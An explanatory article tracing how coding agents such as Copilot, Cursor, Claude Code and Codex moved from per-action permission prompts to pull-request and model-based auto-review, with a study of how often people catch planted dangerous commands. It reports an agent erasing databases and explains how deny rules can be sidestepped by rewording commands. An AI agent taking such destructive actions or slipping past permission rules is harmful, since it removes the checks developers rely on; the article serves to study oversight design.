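# How coding agents moved from step-by-step approval to pull-request review, 2023–2026

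## What a coding agent does and where a person can check it

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands until the task is done. Well-known examples are GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cognition's Devin and OpenAI's Codex. Early versions asked the user to approve each operation before it ran. By late 2026, many agents run with nobody watching and return a finished set of changes for someone to read.

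In action approval, a person (or, more recently, a second AI model) decides whether the agent may take a particular action, such as running a command. In pull-request review, a person examines the finished code and decides whether to add it to the product. A developer can use either check without the other, and some mistakes show up in only one of them.

### How a change enters a program

Developers keep a program's files in a repository, which also stores the history of every file. The software that tracks this history is usually Git, and GitHub is a website where teams share Git repositories and discuss changes to them. A developer records a few related edits together as a commit, with a short message. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of how AI tools affect developers' output, describes the commit as the fundamental unit of version control and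 as a change that developers can reverse. According to GitHub's *Commits*, each commit has a unique ID that identifies what changed, when, and by whom.

On a shared project, a developer usually works on a branch, a separate copy of the code that they can change without affecting anyone else's work. The branch's diff lists, line by line, what it adds and removes. GitHub's *Branches* explains that a pull request compares the latest state of the branch with the point where it split off, so the diff shows the net change. A line added on Monday and removed on Tuesday does not appear in it.

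Most projects also have automated tests, small programs that run parts of the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test of a tax function might check that a price of 100 at a rate of 20 percent comes to 120. Passing tests show only that the code handles the cases somebody thought to test.

A pull request (PR) is a proposal to merge a branch's changes into the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, its page shows the discussion, commits, automated check results and diff, and a box at the bottom shows whether anything still blocks the merge. A reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Administrators can require an approval and passing tests before anyone merges, but GitHub lets them bypass those rules unless the project has disabled that exception. Users typically get the merged changes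 later, when the team packages the code as a release.

### The agent's loop

A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes this cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, such as one for running commands. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user without requesting another tool. One turn of the conversation can include hundreds of tool calls.

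Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again to check the fix. Each of these operations is an action. The agent chooses each action based on the output of the one before, so nobody has a complete list of actions to approve at the start.

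A person can check an action before it happens, because the harness receives the model's request first and can hold it until the person answers. Anthropic points out that Claude Code, the harness, enforces the permission rules. Written instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what the harness allows.

The barrier matters because an agent can affect more than source code. Anthropic notes that Claude Code, when running on a developer's machine, can run any command the developer could. These may include commands that change a database or publish a new version of a website.

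### Local and cloud agents

A local agent works on the developer's machine, while a cloud agent works alone on a remote one. Demirer and colleagues call them sync and async agents. They say a developer monitors a sync agent, reviews its intermediate output and approves changes as they come, while an async agent takes a larger task and reports back when it has finished.

Claude Code and Codex can work either way. Demirer and colleagues argue that for such tools, the distinction depends more on the size of the task and the degree of supervision than on any strict technical boundary. A developer can switch off a local agent's approval prompts and leave it running unattended. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud* says users can watch and steer a cloud session throughout or step away until it is done.

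The cloud versions do not ask for approval at each step. Claude Code's cloud sessions do not offer Manual mode, in which a person approves most actions that could change something. OpenAI's Codex glossary lists approval requests as a feature of the desktop app, the command-line tool and the editor extension, but not the cloud version.

### The plan, the action, the run and the branch

A person can check an agent's work before it starts changing things, before each action, while it runs, and after it has finished. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four slightly different categories: control in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time, and review afterwards. Control in advance covers settings and standing instructions, such as a list of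 things the agent must never delete. Developers write these rules without a particular action in mind, so the rules limit the agent but are not a check on what it does in a given run.

**The plan.** In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a proposal. It normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can then let the agent proceed without routine prompts, let it proceed but approve each edit, or send it back to plan some more. The plan shows the intended approach while changing it still takes almost no work. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed preferred settling the design up front to changing code later. But the plan doesn't contain the code or the exact commands the agent will run, and the agent may depart from it.

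**Each action.** A permission prompt pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses one action. Anthropic gives an example with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. The user can accept once, accept and save an allow rule so that similar commands run without a prompt, or refuse. The user can add a comment to a refusal, which the agent receives as the reason before it continues. This is the only one of the four points where a person sees the operation before it takes effect, but the prompt shows only one command or edit, with little indication of what the agent's actions will produce together.

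While a coding agent runs, a user can watch its actions and their output, and may notice that it is repeating itself or has wandered into unrelated files. In Claude Code, the Escape key stops the agent immediately, and a typed correction reaches it as soon as the current tool calls finish. Watching can cut a mistake short, but unless the agent has to ask for approval first, an action is already under way when the user reads about it. Watching also takes attention that people seem unwilling to give. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never sought out the agent's reasoning.

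When the agent finishes its branch, the reviewer sees the whole change at once, with its test results and a description. Nothing has reached the main version yet, so the reviewer can still reject all of it. This is often the first point at which anyone can judge the design. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about agents that make an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere. Each decision might look sensible in its own permission prompt, but a reviewer can see that they conflict when both appear in the same diff.

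A diff lists only changes to the project's files, so it may not show an agent's other effects, such as deleting a database. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite database erasures by the agent of Replit, a coding service. Such damage is also harder to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can restore it, but Anthropic warns that it cannot do the same for databases, outside services or deployments.

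A reviewer also can't tell that the agent has read a secret, such as a password or an access key, unless the agent copied it into the code. In Claude Code's cloud environments, any command the agent runs can read the values that users have stored as environment variables, so Anthropic advises against putting credentials there.

### One bug fix, checked two ways

Suppose an online shop's invoices are sometimes wrong by a cent when a discount applies, and a developer asks an agent to fix the problem. The agent fixes it in 30 actions. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and the middle column applies the rules of Claude Code's Manual mode to them.

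| Actions | Decisions if every action needs approval | Prompts in Manual mode | What the pull request shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 file reads and searches | 14 | 0 | Nothing |
| 6 edits to code and tests | 6 | 6 | Their net result, as one diff |
| 5 test runs | 5 | 5 | A fresh test run, if the project has automated checks |
| 3 other commands: install packages, reset the test database, reformat the code | 3 | 3 | Only what they changed in the project's files |
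| 1 commit and 1 push, which sends the branch to GitHub | 2 | 2 | The commit and its message |
| **Total: 30** | **30** | **16** | |

If the agent asks before every action, the developer makes 30 decisions. At ten seconds each, these take five minutes, but the developer has to stay nearby for the whole run because the agent stops at every prompt. Real products ask less often. Claude Code lets the agent read project files without approval, which leaves 16 prompts. If the developer saves an allow rule at the first test run, the other four test runs need no prompt, which leaves 12. Accepting all edits for the rest of the session at the first edit removes five more, leaving 7. Even after 30 approvals, the developer has seen the six edits only one at a time and has not yet reviewed the change as a whole.

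In the pull-request version, the developer describes the bug, hands it to a cloud agent and does something else. The agent later produces a branch with, say, 24 lines added and 6 removed in three files. A person then makes two decisions, whether to approve the change and whether to merge it. Each request for changes adds another round of review. The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues felt they had to reread the whole change each time, because the agent might have altered something else.

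How much either method helps depends on the mistake. Suppose the command that resets the test database is misconfigured and points at the shop's live orders. With prompts, the developer can refuse the command before any orders are deleted, but only if they spot the problem, and the prompt shows something like `npm run db:reset`, which doesn't name the database. Someone watching an unprompted run might stop it partway. By the time a reviewer opens the pull request, the orders are gone, and the diff doesn't show the deletion. A cloud agent's protection against this error has to come from limits on what it can reach. For instance, the default environment for Claude Code's cloud sessions connects only to common package registries and other allowlisted domains.

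Suppose one of the 14 reads opens a settings file containing the password for the shop's payment service. A developer who approves every action could refuse the read, but both Manual mode and the pull-request version allow it without asking. Manual mode requires approval for most actions that reach the network, so the developer would probably have a chance to stop the agent from sending the password somewhere, which pull-request review doesn't provide.

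The last mistake is a design mistake. The agent writes a new rounding function although the shop's code already has one, and someone could later change one without changing the other. None of the six edits looks wrong in its own prompt, and the tests pass. A good plan might have revealed the duplication before any code was written. If it didn't, a reviewer who knows the code can see the new function and everything that calls it in one diff, and can reject the change before it reaches the main version.

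## How each product moved the point of approval, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, AI tools suggested code, and most programmers who used them still approved every line before it went into the file. Agents that edit files and run commands arrived in 2024 and 2025, and their makers moved away from step-by-step approval in two ways. Local agents at first asked the user before most consequential actions, and later versions asked less often. Cloud agents ran on separate machines without permission prompts from the start, so after assigning a task, the user usually had nothing to decide until the branch was finished. By the end of 2025, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex each had a local and a cloud version.

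### GitHub Copilot

Copilot began as autocomplete. Programmers wrote code as normal while the model guessed what came next, as the investment firm a16z describes it. Copilot showed a suggested line or block in grey and added it to the file only when the programmer pressed Tab. Copilot Chat, which GitHub made generally available in December 2023, answered questions and drafted longer passages, but the programmer still chose what to insert.

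GitHub released a preview of Copilot's agent mode on 6 February 2025 and began rolling it out to all users of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, that April. Copilot could now edit several files, read the resulting errors and try to fix them. It changed the files directly, and the user could then keep or undo the edits. Copilot still asked before it ran a terminal command.

On 19 May 2025 GitHub launched its cloud agent, initially called Copilot coding agent. A user assigns it an issue (a written bug report or request on GitHub), and it works in a temporary environment on a remote machine and opens a draft pull request, without asking for approval of individual commands. Instead, GitHub let the agent push only to branches it had created, and did not let the person who assigned the task count as the required approver of the result. At launch, someone also had to click a button before the project's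 automated workflows ran on the agent's code, because these can have access to the project's secrets. This click was a form of action approval, but it came after the agent had written the code.

### Devin

Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024, eight months before Cursor's first agent and more than a year before the cloud versions of Copilot and Codex. Devin had a command line, a code editor and a browser on a remote machine. The user described a task in a chat and could watch or comment while Devin worked, but did not approve its commands one by one.

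Cognition opened Devin to general customers in December 2024, at $500 a month for a team. Devin 2.0, released in April 2025, made it easier to run several Devins at once. Devin already worked without approval prompts, and this release gave users an extra chance to step in by showing them a plan they could revise before the work began.

### Cursor

Cursor is a code editor, and its first agent worked inside it. The November 2024 release notes, *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages*, describe an early agent that could choose which files to look at and use the terminal. On 17 December, Cursor (2024) added Yolo Mode, which let the agent run terminal commands automatically. Users who left it off still approved commands themselves.

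Early in 2025, Cursor extended Yolo Mode to tools connected through MCP, a standard for linking agents to outside services. The agent paused after 25 tool calls until the user pressed "continue". This let the user review the work, but it was also a billing limit, since continuing counted as a new request.

Some changes tightened the limits on which commands agents could run automatically. In July 2025 Cursor replaced denylists with allowlists, according to AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*. An allowlist lets only listed commands run without a prompt, whereas a denylist lets every command run unless somebody has forbidden it.

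Cursor 2.0, released in October 2025, made the approval prompt depend on where a command ran. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that on a Mac, with the "Run in Sandbox" setting on, commands ran automatically in a sandbox where they could change the open project but not reach the network. The agent needed the user's approval to go outside it. The company had noticed users allowlisting very broad commands, and chose a sandbox over more detailed allowlists. Team and Enterprise customers did not get the change at first, and anyone could still choose "Ask Every Time".

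Cursor deprecated its "Ask Every Time" option on 22 May 2026, according to the change history in *Run Modes*. New users can't select it, but an empty allowlist has the same effect. On 29 May, Cursor shipped Auto-review as the recommended default. In this mode, allowlisted calls run immediately, other terminal commands run in the sandbox where possible, and a model reviews the rest.

Gomes and McPeak say in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Auto-review became the default for new users, while existing users could enable it in their settings. Some existing users switched without meaning to. When the agent asked to run a command, the approval card contained a ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, pressing Run with the box ticked changed the user's mode from then on, so many later commands could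 run without the user's approval. When a user complained about this in another thread, *Run mode not respected*, the respondent conceded that the design wasn't clear enough about consent.

Cursor's cloud agent, by contrast, never asks for approval of an action because it has a dedicated machine, according to Cursor's documentation. The company opened its Background Agent to all users with version 1.0 in June 2025 (*Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*). According to Tessl, another software company, the agent worked on a remote machine and a separate branch, and users could look at the diff and open a pull request if they were happy with it.

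On 24 February 2026, Cursor announced cloud agents that could control their own computers, use the software they had written and demonstrate the result. In *Cursor's Third Era*, a Latent Space interview published in March, Cursor's Jonas Nelle said that the earlier remote machines had typically been blank, without the setup a project needs. His colleagues had used the agents for small changes to wording, and now used them to build new features. The cloud agents already ran without approval prompts. The release made longer runs practical and gave the reviewer a video as well as a diff.

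Two later releases reduced the user's part in starting the work. In March 2026 Cursor expanded Automations, which start agents on a schedule or after events such as a new bug report or a merged pull request, according to Help Net Security's *Cursor Automations turns code review and ops into background tasks* (2026). On 10 September the company launched Projects, in which one agent plans a large job and assigns the parts to others. The announcement, copied in Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes* (2026), describes large migrations in which engineers read each pull request closely at first and review less as the fixes prove reliable.

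### Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview on 24 February 2025. It could read a project's files freely, but by default it asked before every file write and terminal command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default purposefully conservative. Users could save rules that allowed certain actions, or skip all permission checks by starting the program with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag. Anthropic advised against using the flag outside isolated environments.

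The cloud version followed on 20 October 2025, without those prompts.

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an optional auto mode for the local tool, first for Team customers. A model checks actions before they run, and the user sees a prompt only if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had already set another default might be asked once whether to switch, but Anthropic did not change defaults that users or administrators had pinned. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

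An update on 22 October extended the change beyond programming. Starting the following week, auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

### OpenAI Codex

OpenAI released a command-line coding agent on 16 April 2025 with three approval modes. In Suggest, the default, the agent could read files but had to ask before making any edit or running any command. In Auto Edit, it could edit files without asking but still needed approval to run commands. In Full Auto, it could do both without asking, inside a sandbox with no network access. The cloud version, released as a research preview on 16 May 2025, worked in an isolated container and gave the user a set of changes to inspect, revise or turn into a pull request.

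The local default later moved much closer to Full Auto. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026 Codex recommends a preset for folders under version control that lets it read files, make edits and run commands within the project automatically. It asks before editing anything outside the project or using the network. Under the April 2025 default, the user also had to approve edits within the project.

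Auto-review, released in late April 2026, can take over those remaining requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate agent replaces the user as reviewer, and that the sandbox and its limits stay the same. OpenAI introduced its reviewing model as an option, and in the May settings requests still went to the user by default. Anthropic had also introduced its model as an option in March, whereas Cursor made its own the default for new users at launch.

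### The two routes side by side

The table gives the default at each date, apart from the two rows marked as optional.

| Product | Date | What happens without asking | Remaining human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot suggestions (local) | 2023 | Copilot displays text | Accepting each suggestion |
| Devin (cloud) | 12 March 2024 | Edits and commands on its own machine | The result; watching is optional |
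| Cursor editor agent (local) | November 2024 | Choosing which files to use as context | Terminal commands and proposed edits |
| Copilot agent mode (local) | 6 February 2025, preview | File edits | Terminal commands; keeping or undoing edits |
| Claude Code (local) | 24 February 2025 | File reads | Every file write and command |
| Codex command-line tool (local) | 16 April 2025 | File reads | Every edit and command |
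| Codex (cloud) | 16 May 2025 | Edits and commands in a container | The diff, before or in a pull request |
| Copilot cloud agent | 19 May 2025 | Edits and commands in a temporary environment | The draft pull request; a click to start workflows |
| Cursor Background Agent (cloud) | June 2025 | Edits and commands on a remote machine | The diff and pull request |
| Cursor 2.0 on a Mac (local), optional sandbox setting | October 2025 | Commands inside the sandbox | Requests to leave it |
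| Codex Auto-review (local), optional | April 2026 | Sandboxed actions, and others that the reviewing model approves | Some blocked actions; the finished change |
| Cursor Auto-review (local), new users | 29 May 2026 | Allowlisted, sandboxed or model-approved actions | Some blocked actions; the finished change |
| Claude Code auto mode (local) | 14 August 2026 | Actions that the reviewing model approves | Prompts after repeated blocks; the finished change |

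By mid-2026 a local agent in one of the Auto-review or auto modes could work for a long time without stopping, much as a cloud agent does. Vendors also made it easier to move work between local and cloud agents. Truell and Asif's *Meet the new Cursor* describes sending a session from the laptop to the cloud so that it keeps running while the user is offline. The two still differ in what a wrong command can reach, since a local agent may be working next to the developer's own files and passwords.

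### Why the makers asked for fewer approvals

All three companies that added reviewing models argued that frequent prompts are less safe than they look. Gomes and McPeak write that after enough repetition, people stop reading the requests carefully. Anthropic gave the same reason in August, citing how rarely users refuse a request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI saw two responses among people frustrated by prompts. Some switched to full access, which removes the sandbox as well as the prompts. Others wrote very broad allow rules, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with `python`, which is close to allowing everything.

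Prompt fatigue is a reason to change the approval prompts, but it doesn't settle what should replace them. A company could ask a person to approve only the few actions that are hard to undo. Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI use allow rules and sandboxes to reduce the number of requests, but they also have a model decide many of the risky requests that remain.

The second reason is longer tasks. Anthropic pointed out in its March announcement that a user can't start a large job and walk away if the agent keeps stopping for permission. Trębacz and colleagues write that approval requirements often made long background sessions impossible.

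Running many agents at once is a further reason for the cloud products to move the point of approval, since a developer with ten agents could hardly answer every prompt. Nelle told Latent Space that he expected the next big gain to come from more agents working in parallel, not from one person getting faster results from one model. Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), the programme entry for a talk by Nelle and his colleague Alexi Robbins, adds that local agents compete for one machine's resources and tend to stall at one or two tasks at a time.

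These companies also earn more when agents run longer. Anthropic and OpenAI charge API users for the text their models process, and Cursor charges for usage beyond what a subscription includes. A Chinese-language summary of *Cursor's Third Era* (2026) puts monthly spending, to an order of magnitude, at $20 for autocomplete, $200 for local agents and $1,000 to $10,000 or more for cloud agents. A company whose customers are moving from autocomplete to cloud agents has a strong reason to remove whatever makes an agent wait. Cursor's value depends on such growth. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy the company for $60 billion in stock, according to Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks coding agents.

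The incentive is weaker with customers on flat subscriptions, because a longer run costs the maker money until the customer reaches a limit. In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the reviewing model's usage, and in September Cursor reported that it had cut its users' token costs by 7 percent. Neither step changes the makers' basic interest in more and longer runs. Anthropic presented auto mode as a way to make models such as Claude Opus 5 practical for jobs lasting hours.

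Anthropic also reports that at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it produce about 25 percent more pull requests. The people who chose auto mode may already have been heavier users, so the figure doesn't show how much of the difference the mode caused. Each additional pull request also gives someone more to review.

### Truell's "third era"

In February 2026, Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and chief executive, described these changes as part of a progression through three eras. In the first, a model completes the line a programmer is typing. In the second, the programmer directs an agent by exchanging messages with it. In the third, agents work on larger tasks by themselves for longer, while the programmer defines the problems, runs several agents at once and judges their work. Cursor's later announcement of Projects describes this as a vision of fleets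 of agents taking on entire bodies of work.

Truell's evidence included a chart showing that agents had overtaken Tab, Cursor's autocomplete. The chart shows his second era replacing the first, but not cloud agents replacing local ones, because someone who approves each command in the editor is also using an agent. Latent Space blurred this distinction in its headline for the interview, which said that cloud agents had overtaken Cursor's older editor business. Its introduction said only that people were using agents more than autocomplete. Cloud agents created more than 60 percent of the pull requests merged inside Cursor by September 2026. That is better evidence for the third era, though it comes from one company using its own product.

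The eras also fit Cursor's history better than the industry's. Devin let users delegate work to a remote machine in March 2024, before Cursor had an agent. GitHub launched its cloud agent just over three months after previewing agent mode, too soon for one era to have replaced another. The second and third eras overlap for many users. In the spring of 2026, Truell and Asif themselves wrote that engineers were still micromanaging individual agents and jumping between windows to keep track of them.

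In the claimed third era, people are left to judge results, which works only if they can keep up as the volume grows. Nelle called code review one of the new bottlenecks. He said a short video is a much easier starting point than a giant diff but doesn't replace reading the code.

### Where a person still approves by default

Large organizations have moved more slowly than individual users. In August 2026, auto mode was still optional for Claude Enterprise and for customers who use Claude Code through Anthropic's API or get it from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic planned to make it the default for these customers within about a month, after giving administrators time to review the change. The October update still described the Enterprise change as upcoming, with an email to administrators beforehand. Administrators can set a different default for everyone or turn auto mode off.

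In Cursor, administrators decide which modes their staff can use. Auto-review needs one of two small models, so an organization that blocks Claude Haiku 4.5 for other reasons may unintentionally disable Auto-review, leaving its staff with the allowlist. Separate protections can require a person's approval before the agent deletes files or changes anything outside the project, even in a mode that would otherwise run the action automatically.

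Under the settings OpenAI described in May 2026, Codex still sends the user requests to act outside its boundaries. In a folder without version control, it recommends read-only mode, which requires approval for every edit and command. Administrators can restrict who or what may act as the reviewer.

Anthropic also recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In its forum announcement *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor describes the feature as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and tells anyone who wants strict control to use the allowlist and approve the remaining calls by hand.

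## The permission prompt and how closely people read it

Makers of coding agents argue for fewer permission prompts partly because of approval fatigue, Anthropic's term for users paying less attention to requests as they see more of them. But the prompts are also part of the problem, because even someone who reads a whole request may not be able to tell what the action will do.

### What triggers a prompt and what it shows

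In Manual mode, Claude Code can read project files and run a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, without approval. The harness classifies commands by their text and asks for approval when the text leaves doubt. For example, `find` runs without approval when it only searches for files, but needs approval with the `-delete` option, which removes whatever it finds. Claude Code also asks about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

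By November 2026, new terminal sessions in Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic, so most people now see Manual mode only if they choose it. Copilot in VS Code still asked by default. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, it runs common read-only commands automatically but needs approval for riskier ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. In Copilot's command-line tool, GitHub notes, the commands that can trigger a prompt include `touch`, which usually just creates an empty file, and `node`, which can run any JavaScript program. OpenAI lets Codex users choose a stricter policy than asking only when a command needs to go outside the sandbox, `untrusted`, which requires approval for any command outside a trusted set, or a looser one, `never`, which turns prompts off.

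Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` can offer four answers: "yes", "don't ask again", "no", and one that approves the command and switches to auto mode. Two of these lead to fewer prompts later. The screen doesn't list what the command will change, and `npm test` runs whatever test command the project defines.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe asking Codex to replace one word in one file. The permission prompt showed a line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, edited it with `sed -i` and searched the result. It also included an option to stop being asked about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the user can edit. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script.

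*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most approval prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line, the format that tells the user least. File edits and plan approvals come with more informative formats, diffs and plans. Users therefore get the least information about commands, even though commands can do damage outside the project.

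Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them, and automatic approval to 80. These counts suggest that better-worded prompts would address only a minority of the failures. They don't show how often uninformative prompts or automatic approval cause harm, because people mostly file reports when something has gone wrong.

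### How prompts stop appearing

When a user answers "don't ask again" to `npm test`, Claude Code saves an allow rule for `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text. It stores the rule in a settings file and applies it to every later session in that repository. Users can also write these rules by hand. Copilot's "Always Allow" works similarly and can cover a website, a file, a folder or all commands that start the same way.

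| User's choice in Claude Code | What then runs without a prompt | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | This action | Once |
| Allow edits for the session | File edits | Until the session ends |
| Don't ask again for a command | Commands matching the saved pattern | Until someone removes the rule |
| Allow rule written by hand | Anything matching the pattern | Until someone removes the rule |
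| Bypass mode | Nearly everything | While the mode is on |

The rules match the text of a command, not its effect, so it is easy to allow too much. A rule for `git log *` lets the agent read a project's history, but the shorter `git *` allows every Git command, including ones that throw away uncommitted work. The `python` rules that OpenAI found among its own staff are broader still, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. It is also easy to block too little, because a rule that forbids `git push` misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic therefore warns users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary around the program.

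Claude Code limits the damage from careless clicks in a few ways. When the agent chains several commands, the chain runs without a prompt only if every command in it is allowed. A rule that forbids an action always overrides one that allows it. Claude Code also offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would cover. Even so, each saved answer lets the agent do more without asking. Wang and colleagues call this the most common way for products to reduce interruptions, and the worst for security in the long run.

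Bypass mode removes almost all remaining prompts. Rules that forbid actions still apply, and Claude Code still prompts the user before running a few extreme commands, such as deleting the user's home folder, unless the user turns off that prompt too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic and commercial designs.

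### How often people approve

When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in August 2026, it reported that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93 percent. Anthropic doesn't explain how it sampled either figure, so the rise may come from different users or different prompts rather than less careful reading.

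Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and 62 percent had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites usage records in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners.

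Many of the handwritten rules are very broad. Anthropic writes that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which permits almost as much. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone with a handwritten rule had let the agent run almost anything without asking. In the second, about half had, or roughly 24 percent of all users. Either way, a large group had kept the prompts on but exempted the commands that could do the most harm.

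The 97 percent therefore applies only to the prompts that remained after users had exempted some commands and turned off prompts entirely in other sessions.

A high approval rate also doesn't prove that people weren't reading. Suppose 10,000 prompts include ten dangerous commands. A perfect reader would refuse only those ten and approve the other 99.9 percent. Someone who approves 97 percent refuses 300 prompts, which might include all ten dangerous commands or none. OpenAI's reviewing model, which doesn't get tired, has an even higher approval rate. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, it approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99 percent.

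The comparison with plans has a similar problem. Anthropic uses it to argue that people scrutinize plans more than commands, and they probably do, but people who read both carefully would also reject more plans. A plan contains many choices a reader might want to change, while a request to run the tests contains hardly any. Users ask for those changes by choosing "No, keep planning", which counts as a rejection.

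### The planted command

To find out whether people read permission prompts, a researcher has to know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

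The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent. Claude Code's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic published those totals and the number of times the testers and the model disagreed, so the remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
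| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the model could have stopped a command by refusing it, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, only about half a percentage point more than the model alone. But the testers were answering every prompt, and the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done if the model had passed them only a handful of doubtful cases.

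The testers also got worse as the prompts accumulated, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among users of coding agents, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar drift in pull-request review, where 400 repeat reviewers approved more of agents' changes as they gained experience.

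Fatigue explains only part of the result, though. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of every six dangerous commands. Fewer prompts might have prevented the later decline, but testers would still have approved most of the dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands, may not have read them, or may have seen no reason to care.

The 13.6 percent figure is probably too low for developers working on their own projects. Anthropic ran the experiment to support a product change it wanted to make, and it tested its own model on commands that its article doesn't list. The testers weren't working on their own code and had no files to lose. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, in which case approving the command wasn't careless. A developer responsible for a company's database has more reason to read the prompt,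 and probably knows better which commands belong in the task.

Other features of the study should have made the task easier. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work can look ordinary. Developers would have to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the model on this test.

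The experiment measured only whether testers caught harmful commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands they refused, and a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 harmful ones but made the agent useless. Anthropic also says little about who the testers were, describing them as professional testers in the text and as developers in the chart caption.

Simon Willison, a developer who blogs about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that the model still let 11 percent of the commands through. Anthropic had earlier conceded that switching to the model is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve each action by hand. The August experiment does not refute that judgment, because it compared the model with a typical tester rather than a careful reviewer.

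### How practitioners say they decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests, interviewing 18 between June and August 2026 and then surveying 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could give more than one answer about how they read a request. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skim, and 20.6 percent approve by default. Some look at just one part, such as the file name (31.8 percent) or the command or title (25.2 percent).

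Most respondents look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6 percent) and at requests they didn't expect (63.6 percent). Almost all (98.1 percent) are more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2 percent are more willing to approve requests in an isolated environment. The last figure supports the suspicion that some of Anthropic's testers relaxed because nothing real was at stake.

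Closely reading only the requests that look dangerous is a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only if people can tell at a glance which requests are risky. An agent might ask to run a script that deletes files, without the word "delete" appearing in the request. Someone with this habit would approve the script after a glance, even if they meant to be careful about deletion.

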